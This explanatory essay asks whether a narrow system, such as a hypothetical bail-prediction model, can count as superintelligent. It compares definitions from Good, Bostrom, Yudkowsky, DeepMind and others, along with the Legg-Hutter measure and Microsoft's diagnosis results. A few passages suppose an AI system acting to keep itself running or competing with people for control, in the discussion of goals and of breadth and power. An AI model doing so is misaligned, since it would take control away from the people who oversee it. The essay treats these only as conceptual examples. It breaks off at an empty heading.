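# Can a narrow computing system be superintelligent without general, goal-directed capability?

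## The question and the terms it needs

Superintelligence usually means a machine intellect far beyond that of humans, but writers on artificial intelligence disagree about what a machine must do to qualify. Many follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who reserves the word for a system that is far better than people in virtually all domains of interest. Others apply it to a system that far outperforms people in one domain. They also disagree about whether such a machine must have goals or could simply answer questions. Computers have beaten the best humans at some single tasks for decades, so superintelligence already exists under the single-domain definition but not under Bostrom's.

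### The bail model

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, this decision rests on a prediction, which in New York is supposed to be only about whether the defendant would fail to return to court if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained one of their models to predict the judge's decision from facts such as the defendant's criminal history and current charge, without any information on who returned to court. The model estimated how likely judges were to jail a person of that description.

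The researchers then tested these estimates as a rule for deciding whom to jail. They began with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, and compared two ways of jailing more of them. The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed an extra 6.6 percentage points of defendants and cut failures to appear by 9.9%. Jailing the same number by following the model's estimates would have cut them by 13.4%. So a statistical model of the judges' decisions ranked defendants better than the judges did. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute this to noise. Judges react to things outside the record, perhaps the defendant's appearance or the judge's own mood, and on average those reactions make the ranking worse.

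The evidence does not show that this model beats every expert, because it comes from a simulation on past cases that compares the model with groups of judges. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) compared statistical rules with 23 individual judges and found that the rules outperformed nearly all of them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the wider literature and reports mixed results, including a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free, which *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) treats as an inherent difficulty in comparing machines with judges.

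Suppose a later version removes the doubt. It learns from a much larger set of judges' decisions and ranks defendants by flight risk far better than any living judge. It can do nothing else, so it cannot pass sentence, explain the law of bail or advise the defendant. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) criticizes earlier models of criminal cases for collapsing a whole case into a single prediction target, and the imagined bail model has the same limitation.

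The question of whether the bail model is superintelligent conflates how well a system performs, how many tasks it performs that well, and whether it pursues goals. The bail model ranks very high on performance and about as low as a working system can on the other two.

### Training, prediction, search and reinforcement learning

Most modern AI systems consist of a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. A computer runs the formula on an example, scores the output, shifts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this a huge number of times. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes a network that labels pictures. Its output is a probability for each label, and training raises the probability of the correct one. The New York bail model is a different kind of formula, a collection of small decision trees,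 and its training adds the trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. In both cases, training searches for the version of the formula with the smallest prediction error.

Prediction, in this technical sense, means estimating a fact missing from the input, such as the label of a photograph, a judge's decision, or the next word of a text. The fact does not have to be about the future.

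Search means examining possibilities before choosing one. A traditional chess engine lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, several moves deep. It scores the position at the end of each line and plays the move that leaves it best placed against the strongest reply. Training can supply the scoring formula, but the engine searches during the game.

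In reinforcement learning, a system learns from scores given to its own attempts, without needing a record of the right answer. It acts, receives an observation and a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that its later actions collect more reward. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned both from professionals' games and from games against itself. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also go through both kinds of training, first learning to predict text and then undergoing reinforcement learning, which shapes how they behave.

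In each case, the system's objective is the quantity that goes up or down as the procedure runs. For the bail model it is prediction error, and for a chess engine it is the score of the position.

### Three scales

A narrow system performs one task or a small family of tasks and cannot apply its skill to other tasks. A general system performs, or can learn to perform, most of the cognitive tasks that people do. Many systems fall in between. *Narrow AI*, a glossary entry on the online forum LessWrong, places language models there because the domain of text is large but does not cover everything.

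A system's breadth depends on what it can do once trained, not on how many objectives it was trained on. Aguirre gives a good reason not to call language models narrow just because they are trained only to predict words. Text contains the products of many different skills, so a system that predicts it well has to acquire a fair number of them. Training on a single objective can also produce a system that does exactly one task, such as the bail model.

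*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers a finer set of measures, grading systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy is the ability to affect an environment, weighted by how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity rises from no goal, through a single goal, to goals that a system must break into many subgoals and balance against each other. Generality ranges from mastery of one task to the whole range of human cognitive work.

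The gradings show that a system can score high on one dimension and low on another. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, is more general but less autonomous, with 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but only 2 for generality, because it only drives. These examples are old for the field, but their age doesn't affect the point.

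None of the four dimensions measures skill. AlphaGo receives a 1 for efficacy, despite its skill at Go, because its moves change nothing outside the game. Performance therefore needs its own scale. A scheme by Morris and colleagues has one, which compares systems with skilled adults and is separate from its measure of breadth. A system is superhuman at a stated task if it does that task better than every human, whatever its ability at other tasks. The useful measure for goals is goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuit of a goal explains what a system does. It draws on both autonomy and goal complexity in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme.

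Five familiar systems fall on the three scales roughly as follows.

| System | Performance | Generality | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Superhuman at arithmetic | A small family of tasks | None |
| Chess engine | Superhuman at chess | One game | Slight, and only on the board |
| Protein-structure predictor | Superhuman at its task | A small family of tasks | None |
| Language model answering one question | Uneven, superhuman at some tasks | Wide | Little |
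| The same model run as an agent | Uneven, with tools filling some gaps | Wide | Considerable |

High performance alone does not make a system intelligent. A calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it only follows fixed instructions, and hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

A system such as DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. People cannot work out the shape by looking at the sequence, and the main alternative is to measure it in a laboratory. A prediction may save a biologist years of work, but the system does nothing to get anyone to use it.

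The language model is the only system that appears twice. When it is asked a single question, it returns text and stops, which gives it little chance to show persistence. To run it as an agent, developers add software that passes its output to tools such as a web browser, feeds back the results, and calls for another step until the task is finished. If a command fails, the model can now try another. The weights can be identical in both rows. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise observe that their profiles can vary hugely for one underlying model, depending on its tools and setting. So the question "does this model have goals?" may have no answer until we know how the model is being run.

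A system's position on one scale does not logically determine its position on another, though the scales could still tend to rise together in practice. This independence is different from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. That thesis is about which goals a capable system might have, and leaves open whether it must have any.

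### Objectives and goals

A goal is a state of the world that a system chooses its actions to bring about, adapting when something obstructs it. The chess engine has an objective but not a goal in this sense. It optimises for checkmate on the board, and if the opponent blocks one attack it finds another. If someone goes to unplug the computer, though, the engine keeps calculating moves. A human player desperate to win might protect the cable, but the engine searches only over positions and legal moves, none of which represent the cable, so it cannot choose a move in order to keep the power on.

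Some researchers draw this line differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit AlphaGo with the goal of maximising its probability of winning, and Aguirre likewise describes winning as the goal of a Go-playing system. This is reasonable, because these programs meet the definition within the game. The disagreement mostly disappears once we specify how much of the world the goal covers. A chess engine's goal, if one calls it that, covers only the sixty-four squares of the board. A system that took steps to keep itself running would have to represent far more of the world, and its behaviour would have to depend on that representation.

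List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines an intentional agent as an entity that acts in a goal-directed manner, based on beliefs about how things are and desires about how they should be. To test whether something is an agent, he adapts an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asks whether ascribing beliefs and desires to it explains its behaviour well. For Dennett, any system we can usefully predict in this way is an intentional system by definition, whereas List treats a good explanation only as evidence that the agency is real.

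The bail model does poorly on either version. "It estimates what judges would do" predicts its behaviour better than "it wants to keep dangerous people in jail." But List also warns against assuming that a system trained on a simple objective has nothing like beliefs. Training that merely minimises error could leave a network with internal states that function as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. On this view, whether a given system has such states is largely an empirical matter.

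### Tools, oracles and agents

An agent observes, acts repeatedly, and pursues goals through its actions. Tool AI and oracles return an analysis or an answer and leave all action to people. "Oracle" refers to a system that answers questions, while "tool" is used more loosely. Aguirre, for example, uses "Tool AI" to include competent agents as long as they are narrow and controllable. The bail model is a tool in the stricter sense, because it produces a number and a judge signs the order.

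A tool that leaves action to people is not necessarily harmless or useful, because its effects depend on what people do with its answers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, in which judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time. Their rates of wrong decisions about reoffending were not significantly different from those of judges who worked without the score. That score was much simpler than the imagined bail model. Still, the trial suggests that even a superb answer may change very little, though it could change a great deal if every court followed it.

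### Three views of the word

On the first view, superintelligence must be general, so getting better at bail decisions would not bring the bail model any closer to being superintelligent. On the second, superintelligence can be confined to one domain, so a system that far outperforms the best humans in one domain is a domain superintelligence, whatever else it fails to do. On the third, superintelligence must be general but needs no goals, so a machine could outperform people at nearly everything and still be an oracle.

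A forecaster has to choose a definition of superintelligence before considering evidence about progress. If superhuman performance in one domain is enough, chess engines already qualify and there is nothing left to forecast. If the term requires superhuman performance in nearly every domain, the date depends on the tasks at which machines are weakest. Also requiring independent action can push the date back further. Definitions of the related term "artificial general intelligence" can vary widely too. According to leaked documents that Aguirre mentions, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion.

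Judgements of danger shift in the same way. Aguirre, whose essay argues against building superintelligence, thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that people can govern systems which lack one of the three. Even a reader who doubts his remedy can accept that these properties bring different risks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect highly specialised agents to cause trouble mostly within their own domains, while a general agent may carry risks from one sector to another. A ban on "superintelligence" in the domain sense would cover chess engines as well as the bail model. The bail model would be exempt from a ban on general, autonomous systems, although a court that trusted it too much could still jail the wrong people.

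## The view that superintelligence must be general

The oldest definition in this debate is also one of the strictest. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Good was hopeful about it and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though he added that it would have to be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

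Bostrom's definition is nearly as broad. His 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in "practically every field", and he counts wisdom and social skills among the fields as well as creative scientific work. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the phrase became "virtually all domains of interest". A machine that beat everyone at everything except one minor skill would therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, meets neither. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom says it is not a superintelligence because it is smart only within chess.

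*Superintelligent*, an entry by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the online reference site Arbital, requires a superintelligence to excel in every cognitive domain. Yudkowsky grades performance within a domain on five levels, from subhuman to optimal. A "weakly superhuman" system beats all humans most of the time, while a "strongly superhuman" one is better than all of them by a significant margin. A superintelligence must be either strongly superhuman or optimal in each domain. The definition accepts optimal performance because any careful adult can force a draw in games like tic-tac-toe, so no machine could qualify if it had to be strongly superhuman at everything.

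Yudkowsky also says that people would be unable to predict the direction of such a machine's mistakes, for example by guessing that it will underestimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun by 10%. They would also be unable to find a plan that serves its aims better than its own. A machine that people can reliably correct in even one field does not meet this standard.

### The DeepMind threshold

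*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines artificial superintelligence as a general intelligence that is superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. It excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo by name because each is superhuman in only one domain. Good and Bostrom compared the machine with the best individual people, but this paper sets a higher bar by comparing it with large, well-organised groups of experts.

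They illustrate this with a group of tens of thousands of experts, about the size of a research field or a large corporation. The experts coordinate well and spend ten years on one problem, using only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such groups and do the work at least ten times faster.

The 2010 date matters because people with better tools can do more, so without a fixed date, any comparison with "humans" would become harder to win as technology improves. In the extreme case, the experts could spend their ten years building a superintelligence and then give it the problem. Genewein and colleagues considered a different test, on which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people no longer improves its results. They set it aside, partly because people working with powerful AI might keep improving its results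 for a long time, which would make the test much harder to pass.

Genewein and colleagues accept that a system that performs a broad set of tasks at expert level, but no higher, would arguably be a lesser form of superintelligence. This is reasonable, since no living person is an expert in medicine, contract law, metallurgy and Mandarin poetry at once.

### Calculators and consequences

One argument for requiring breadth is that the word "superintelligence" would otherwise be nearly useless. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a page from a website that tries to correct misconceptions about AI, argues that if superintelligence means exceeding human ability, then pocket calculators have been superintelligent at arithmetic for decades, and dogs are superintelligent at catching drug smugglers. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, Wilks (2019) similarly explained that Bostrom's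 definition needs its "many domains" because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Neither source endorses Bostrom's alarm about superintelligence, so people on both sides of that dispute support the general definition.

The calculator argument shows only that beating people at some task is not enough for superintelligence. Someone who favours a single-domain definition can accept that and insist on a domain that takes real intelligence to master. But people tend to stop thinking a domain requires real intelligence once machines master it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, recall that people once treated memory and mental arithmetic as hallmarks of intelligence. Both are now trivial for machines, and even chess yielded largely to brute-force search. The same could easily happen with protein folding or bail prediction.

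A better argument starts from why people care about superintelligence. They expect it to transform science and the economy, or to take control away from humans, and a machine confined to one task could not do most of this.

Self-improvement is the original example, but it supports the general view less directly than it may seem. Read literally, Good's argument relies only on the machine's ability to design machines, so a system that did this superbly and nothing else could start the explosion. A natural reply is that designing an intelligent machine, unlike playing chess, involves many different tasks. It takes mathematics, programming, knowledge of hardware, and judgement about which experiments to run and which results to trust. Good thought it would also require a better understanding of the human brain, or human thought, or both. A system that could do all this would be fairly general,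 though it is far from obvious that it would need social skills, which Bostrom includes in his definition.

François Chollet, a machine learning researcher whom AI Myths quotes at length, rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argues that the ability to design AI lies mostly in shared tools outside our heads, and that brainpower was never a significant bottleneck. If he is right, self-improvement gives no reason to define superintelligence as general, or to prefer any other definition.

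The link between breadth and power is stronger. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, attributes humanity's dominant position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. Brains produced complex social organisation as well as scientific, technical and economic advances. A machine competing with people for control would have to cope with all of these. If it designed brilliant weapons but understood nothing about money, persuasion or supply chains, it would need people to build and deploy the weapons, and they could refuse. A narrow system can still shift power, but the advantage goes to its owner rather than the machine.

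### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter, who also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a formula that lets us compare a machine that is fairly good at everything with one that is brilliant at a single task, which verbal definitions do not. They condensed informal definitions of intelligence, about 70 according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), into one idea, the general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

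An environment here is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. It could be a board game or a simulated economy. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's universal intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where π is the agent, E is the set of environments, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short loop can print it, while a random string of that length almost certainly has no short program. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more.

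Some weighting is unavoidable because giving infinitely many environments equal weight would not produce a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. We regard 10 as the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

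Deep Blue scores low on the measure, as the general view implies it should. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly in almost all others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that program can exploit at least some regularities in a huge range of environments. They also note that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

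A made-up case with three environments shows how the sum works. Their shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A generalist scores 0.6 in each environment. A specialist scores 1 in its own environment and 0.1 in the other two.

| Agent | Reward where K = 1 | Reward where K = 2 | Reward where K = 3 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
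| Specialist in the K = 3 environment | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Specialist in the K = 1 environment | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5375 |

When the specialty is the most complex environment, the specialist gets 0.125 from it and 0.075 from the other two combined, for a total of 0.2, and loses badly to the generalist. If the specialty is the simplest environment, the score rises to about 0.54, enough to beat the generalist, even though the specialist is no broader than before. With equal weights, the generalist would win in both cases, by 0.6 to 0.4. With these rewards, a specialist wins whenever its own environment has more than five-ninths of the total weight, and the simplest environment (K = 1) has four-sevenths.

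So the measure favours breadth only when no small group of environments dominates the sum, and in the full version simple environments do. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with a K of 100 or less. A realistic simulation of a courtroom or a research laboratory would surely need a far longer program than that, so the fields in Bostrom's definition would contribute almost nothing directly to the score.

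### Who sets the weights

The length of a program also depends on its language. In the theory, choosing a language means choosing a reference universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, however complex the environment, but because K is in the exponent, a difference of ten bits can multiply or divide a weight by about a thousand. In the three-environment example, a change of reference machine could make the specialist's environment the simplest instead of the most complex. The specialist would then overtake the generalist even though its abilities had not changed.

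Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of reference machine brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. Their proof gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent being scored acts as the chosen agent would, and that permanently stops giving reward after the first deviation. The choice of reference machine can also lower the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed and that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. If nearly all the weight is on an environment that punishes AIXI's first move, its score falls almost to zero.

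Leike and Hutter regard such reference machines as unnatural. In their construction, the description of the rigged machine contains the favoured program, so it is long when the measure is rigged for a chess engine but short when it is rigged for an agent that does nothing. A general rule for picking out natural machines has proved hard to find. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of weights he sought does not exist. In 2007, Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, which may be true but assumes we can already tell which machines are simple.

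This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped the formula would prove that intelligence is general, because someone must first decide that many different environments matter and choose weights accordingly. It is less of a problem for Genewein and colleagues, who do not use the score literally and could not, since no program can compute K in general. They use the formula to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, and they leave where their own threshold lies to judgement.

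### Reward and goals

The formula also differs from Bostrom's definition by treating intelligence as success at achieving goals. It adds up the reward an agent earns across environments, each of which supplies its own goals. Legg and Hutter place no limits on how an agent works internally, but to score well across many environments, it has to discover what each one rewards and keep obtaining it, which comes close to pursuing a goal.

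Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, defines superintelligence without mentioning goals. The definition requires only that a system greatly outperform the best human brains, and leaves open how it is built and whether it is conscious. An oracle could therefore qualify, at least if a system can be good at predicting events without being good at steering them. Yudkowsky's entry is closer to Legg and Hutter's position. He writes that calling something superintelligent usually implies that it has all the properties of an advanced agent, and his tic-tac-toe player might sabotage its opponent if it badly wanted to win a real match. Requiring generality therefore does not settle whether a superintelligence must have goals.

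### Are humans general?

Chollet also objects to the general view itself, arguing that every intelligent system we know of is highly specialised. In the passages that AI Myths quotes, he describes an octopus as specialised in being an octopus and a human as specialised in being human, and says a human brain would probably fail in an octopus's body. Legg and Hutter partly agree. They note that much of the human brain handles information from the human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher on their measure than some learning algorithms. If humans are not general, it seems odd to require a machine to be general when it only has to surpass them.

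Defenders of the general view can accept all of this, because the comparison does not have to cover every possible task. Bostrom refers to domains of interest, and Genewein and colleagues to domains of human interest and activity. A superintelligence has to outperform people at the things people do and care about, such as science, trade, law and conversation. Genewein and colleagues suggest changing the Legg-Hutter score to match, either by restricting it to tasks of current and future human interest or by giving those tasks more weight. AIXI would lose many of its mathematical guarantees under a strict restriction, but Bostrom's definition does not rely on them.

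The drawback of this reply is that "general" now means something like "as broad as human life", and someone has to decide what belongs on the list and how finely to divide it. Predicting flight risk could be one entry among thousands or a small part of an entry called "law". This choice hardly matters for the bail model, AlphaFold or AlphaGo, which fail on any sensible list. The difficult case would be a system far ahead of everyone in mathematics, programming and most of the sciences, but poor at negotiating and judging character. Good and Yudkowsky would have to exclude it. Under Bostrom's definition, the answer depends on how many exceptions "virtually all" allows, and he gives no number.

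## The view that superintelligence can be confined to one domain

Bostrom allows for a superintelligence that excels in only one domain. In his 2014 book, he excludes chess programs from his definition, then adds that some kinds of "domain-specific superintelligence" could be important. His example is an engineering superintelligence, which would vastly outperform the best human minds at engineering. He says he will state the restriction whenever he uses the word this way, so "superintelligence" without a qualifier means a general system.

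Under the domain view, a machine that is far ahead of everyone in mathematics and science but poor at negotiating is a scientific superintelligence but not a diplomatic one. Nobody has to decide how many exceptions "virtually all" allows.

The best argument for this view is that AI can transform one field without affecting others. If a machine designed drugs far better than any company's chemists could, patients would benefit and competitors would go bankrupt whether or not the machine could draft a contract. People need a word for such a system, and "superhuman" is too weak because it also covers a machine that barely beats the best person. Naming the domain also weakens the calculator argument, since calling a calculator "superintelligent at arithmetic" is harmless.

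Bostrom would probably reply that the most important consequences are different. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a passage from his book in which he writes that some profound issues arise only with machines general enough to replace humans in every domain.

### The superhuman narrow cell

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave narrow systems their own category in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate performance separately from generality, which here means the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. The resulting matrix has six levels of performance and two columns, narrow and general, and is shown here with some of their examples.

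| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowdsourced human work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT and other chatbots of 2023 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators | None in 2023 |
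| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None in 2023 |

The superhuman narrow cell contains AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish, and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaGo is one level lower, perhaps because it lost one of its five games against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The imagined bail model would belong in the superhuman cell if it outperformed every judge. Calculators are at level 0 because Morris and colleagues do not count them as AI.

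In the general column, a system must meet the standard on most of a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills, so a weak general system cannot reach the top level through one exceptional ability.

The matrix only partly supports the view that superintelligence can be confined to one domain. Morris and colleagues rate narrow and general systems by the same standard, so AlphaFold counts as fully superhuman at its task. But they call it "superhuman narrow AI" and reserve "artificial superintelligence" for general systems at the same level. Percentiles also cannot show how far a system surpasses humans, because a machine that barely beats the world champion has already reached the top level.

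Chess has a better measure for this. In the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is $d$ points below the opponent's can expect an average score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A gap of 100 points gives the weaker player about 0.36 per game, while a gap of 700 gives less than 0.02. The best engines have ratings roughly 700 points above the highest that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player on record, ever reached. Engines and people mostly play in separate pools, so the comparison is rough, but it gives "far above the best humans" a fairly clear meaning in chess. Few other domains have anything like it.

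Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from using a system as a tool to letting it act as an agent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that autonomy describes how people and the system work together and is not a condition for reaching any performance level. This is because people choose how much to delegate. The bail model would rank defendants equally accurately whether a court gave its estimate to a judge or let it jail people without review. More capable systems make more kinds of delegation possible, but people don't have to delegate in those ways.

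The two columns are crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality is a matter of degree, so their own scheme divides it into five levels. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between the two for systems that handle diverse tasks across several domains. An engineering superintelligence would fit best there, because engineering includes many tasks. A superintelligence has to be broader to cover a more interesting domain.

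### Specialisation as the goal

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* and argue that generality is the wrong target for AI research. They propose replacing the goal of artificial general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can "learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also supply skills that humans lack.

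Goldfeder and colleagues begin, like Chollet, by denying that human intelligence is general. Evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, such as moving around and recognising objects, and we overlook how bad we are at others. Carlsen looks brilliant at chess because we compare him with other people, but a program that plays much better is not especially hard to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

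They then set three criteria for a good definition of the field's goal.

- **It must be feasible.** They reject Legg and Hutter's definition because no system with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment.
- **It must be internally consistent.** A definition that claims to describe general intelligence but covers only what humans can do, or only paid work, fails this test.
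- **It must be assessable.** OpenAI describes its goal as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues object that testing this would take an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

Their own definition is easier to assess in one respect, because researchers can measure how quickly a system learns a new task. But it still covers "anything important", so someone has to list the important tasks and test whether the system can learn them, and that list could grow as fast as OpenAI's.

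The case for specialisation rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, published by Wolpert and Macready in 1997. Roughly, it shows that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with a fixed budget of energy and computation can usually gain more by concentrating on a few tasks. They see the same pattern in biology, where a generalist organism rarely has the ideal traits for any one environment.

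This is a good argument against systems that are supposed to excel at literally everything, but it is much weaker against Bostrom's definition, which covers only domains of interest. Almost all the problems in the theorem's average have no pattern that anyone could learn, and it doesn't matter if a system does badly on them. Problems that people care about often share structure, so skill at one can help with another. A program that learns to read English for medical questions can use much of that skill on legal ones. How much specialists gain in practice is therefore an empirical question.

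Superhuman adaptable intelligence is not a narrow system either, because it must be able to learn any important task, even if it performs only a few at once. The bail model does not qualify because it can learn nothing beyond bail. Goldfeder and colleagues support specialised performance but want very broad learning. Their paper shows why a specialist might be more useful than a generalist, but it does not show that a system limited to one task should be called superintelligent.

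### Intelligence without a single line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more basic objection. They deny that there is a single scale of intelligence, on which writers often place narrow AI, human-level AI and superintelligence at successive points. They describe general intelligence in much the same way as Legg and Hutter, but they see no non-arbitrary way to combine success at so many goals in so many environments into one number.

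Suppose the best humans score 50 in both mathematics and negotiation, while a machine scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in negotiation. If the two domains count equally, the machine averages 60, above the humans' 50. If negotiation counts three times as much as mathematics, the machine averages 45, below the humans' 50. Whether the machine is "more intelligent than humans" therefore depends on how the domains are weighted.

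Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman abilities and surprising failures that does not match any familiar human pattern. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "savant" for systems that are superhuman in restricted applications and far below people elsewhere. Schneider classifies both savants and superintelligences as kinds of "hyperintelligence". This classification supports much of the domain view, including the idea that a savant is more than a primitive stage on the way to human-level AI.

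A system that outperformed people at everything would be above human on any reasonable weighting. If the machine scored 90 in mathematics and 55 in negotiation, for example, it would beat the humans however we weighted the two. Bostrom's definition comes close to requiring superiority at everything, so it holds up fairly well against the argument. The arbitrary weights matter mainly for systems with serious weaknesses.

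The domain view also runs into difficulty if intelligence isn't measured on a single line, because a domain is rarely one task. Medicine includes reading scans, choosing tests, operating, and speaking honestly with frightened patients. A system can be superhuman at some of these and useless at others, so to call it a "medical superintelligence" we would again have to decide how much each task counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that superhuman insight and odd errors can occur even within one domain.

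### A claim about medicine

In June 2025, Microsoft published an announcement called *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. The company's researchers had turned 304 difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. The player first saw a short description of the patient and then had to ask questions or order tests, each with an estimated cost. A language model revealed a finding only when the player asked for it. Another model compared the player's final diagnosis with the published one.

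Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses a general-purpose language model rather than one specialised for medicine. It coordinates the model through several roles, which include proposing diagnoses, choosing tests, challenging the leading theory and watching costs. With OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, or 85.5% in its most accurate configuration, while 21 practising physicians from the United States and Britain averaged 20%. At the 80% setting, the system also spent about a fifth less on tests than the physicians did.

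The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage because they were generalists facing cases that would normally go to specialists. They were also not allowed to use colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI tools, most of which doctors use at work. The result shows that the system beat unaided generalists on unusual puzzles, but it provides little evidence of how a hospital team would have done, and the DeepMind threshold described earlier requires a machine to beat much larger groups. The cases were also selected for being difficult and instructive, while many real patients have minor illnesses or nothing wrong with them, and doctors must avoid ordering unnecessary invasive tests for them.

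Microsoft's researchers acknowledged these limits and said that the system needed further testing on everyday cases. In November 2025, when Microsoft announced a team to pursue what it calls "humanist superintelligence", its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Reuters that he had a "line of sight" to medical superintelligence within two to three years. Suleyman has a product to promote, but his prediction shows that Microsoft did not consider the 2025 result to be medical superintelligence.

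The example also shows that a system used in one domain is not necessarily confined to it. The task was narrow, but the underlying model could have written a sonnet or debugged a program. Microsoft improved its diagnoses by organising how it worked, without removing its other abilities. So "domain superintelligence" can describe a broad system that someone uses for one purpose, as well as a system confined in the stronger sense of having only one ability.

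### Executive Order 14434

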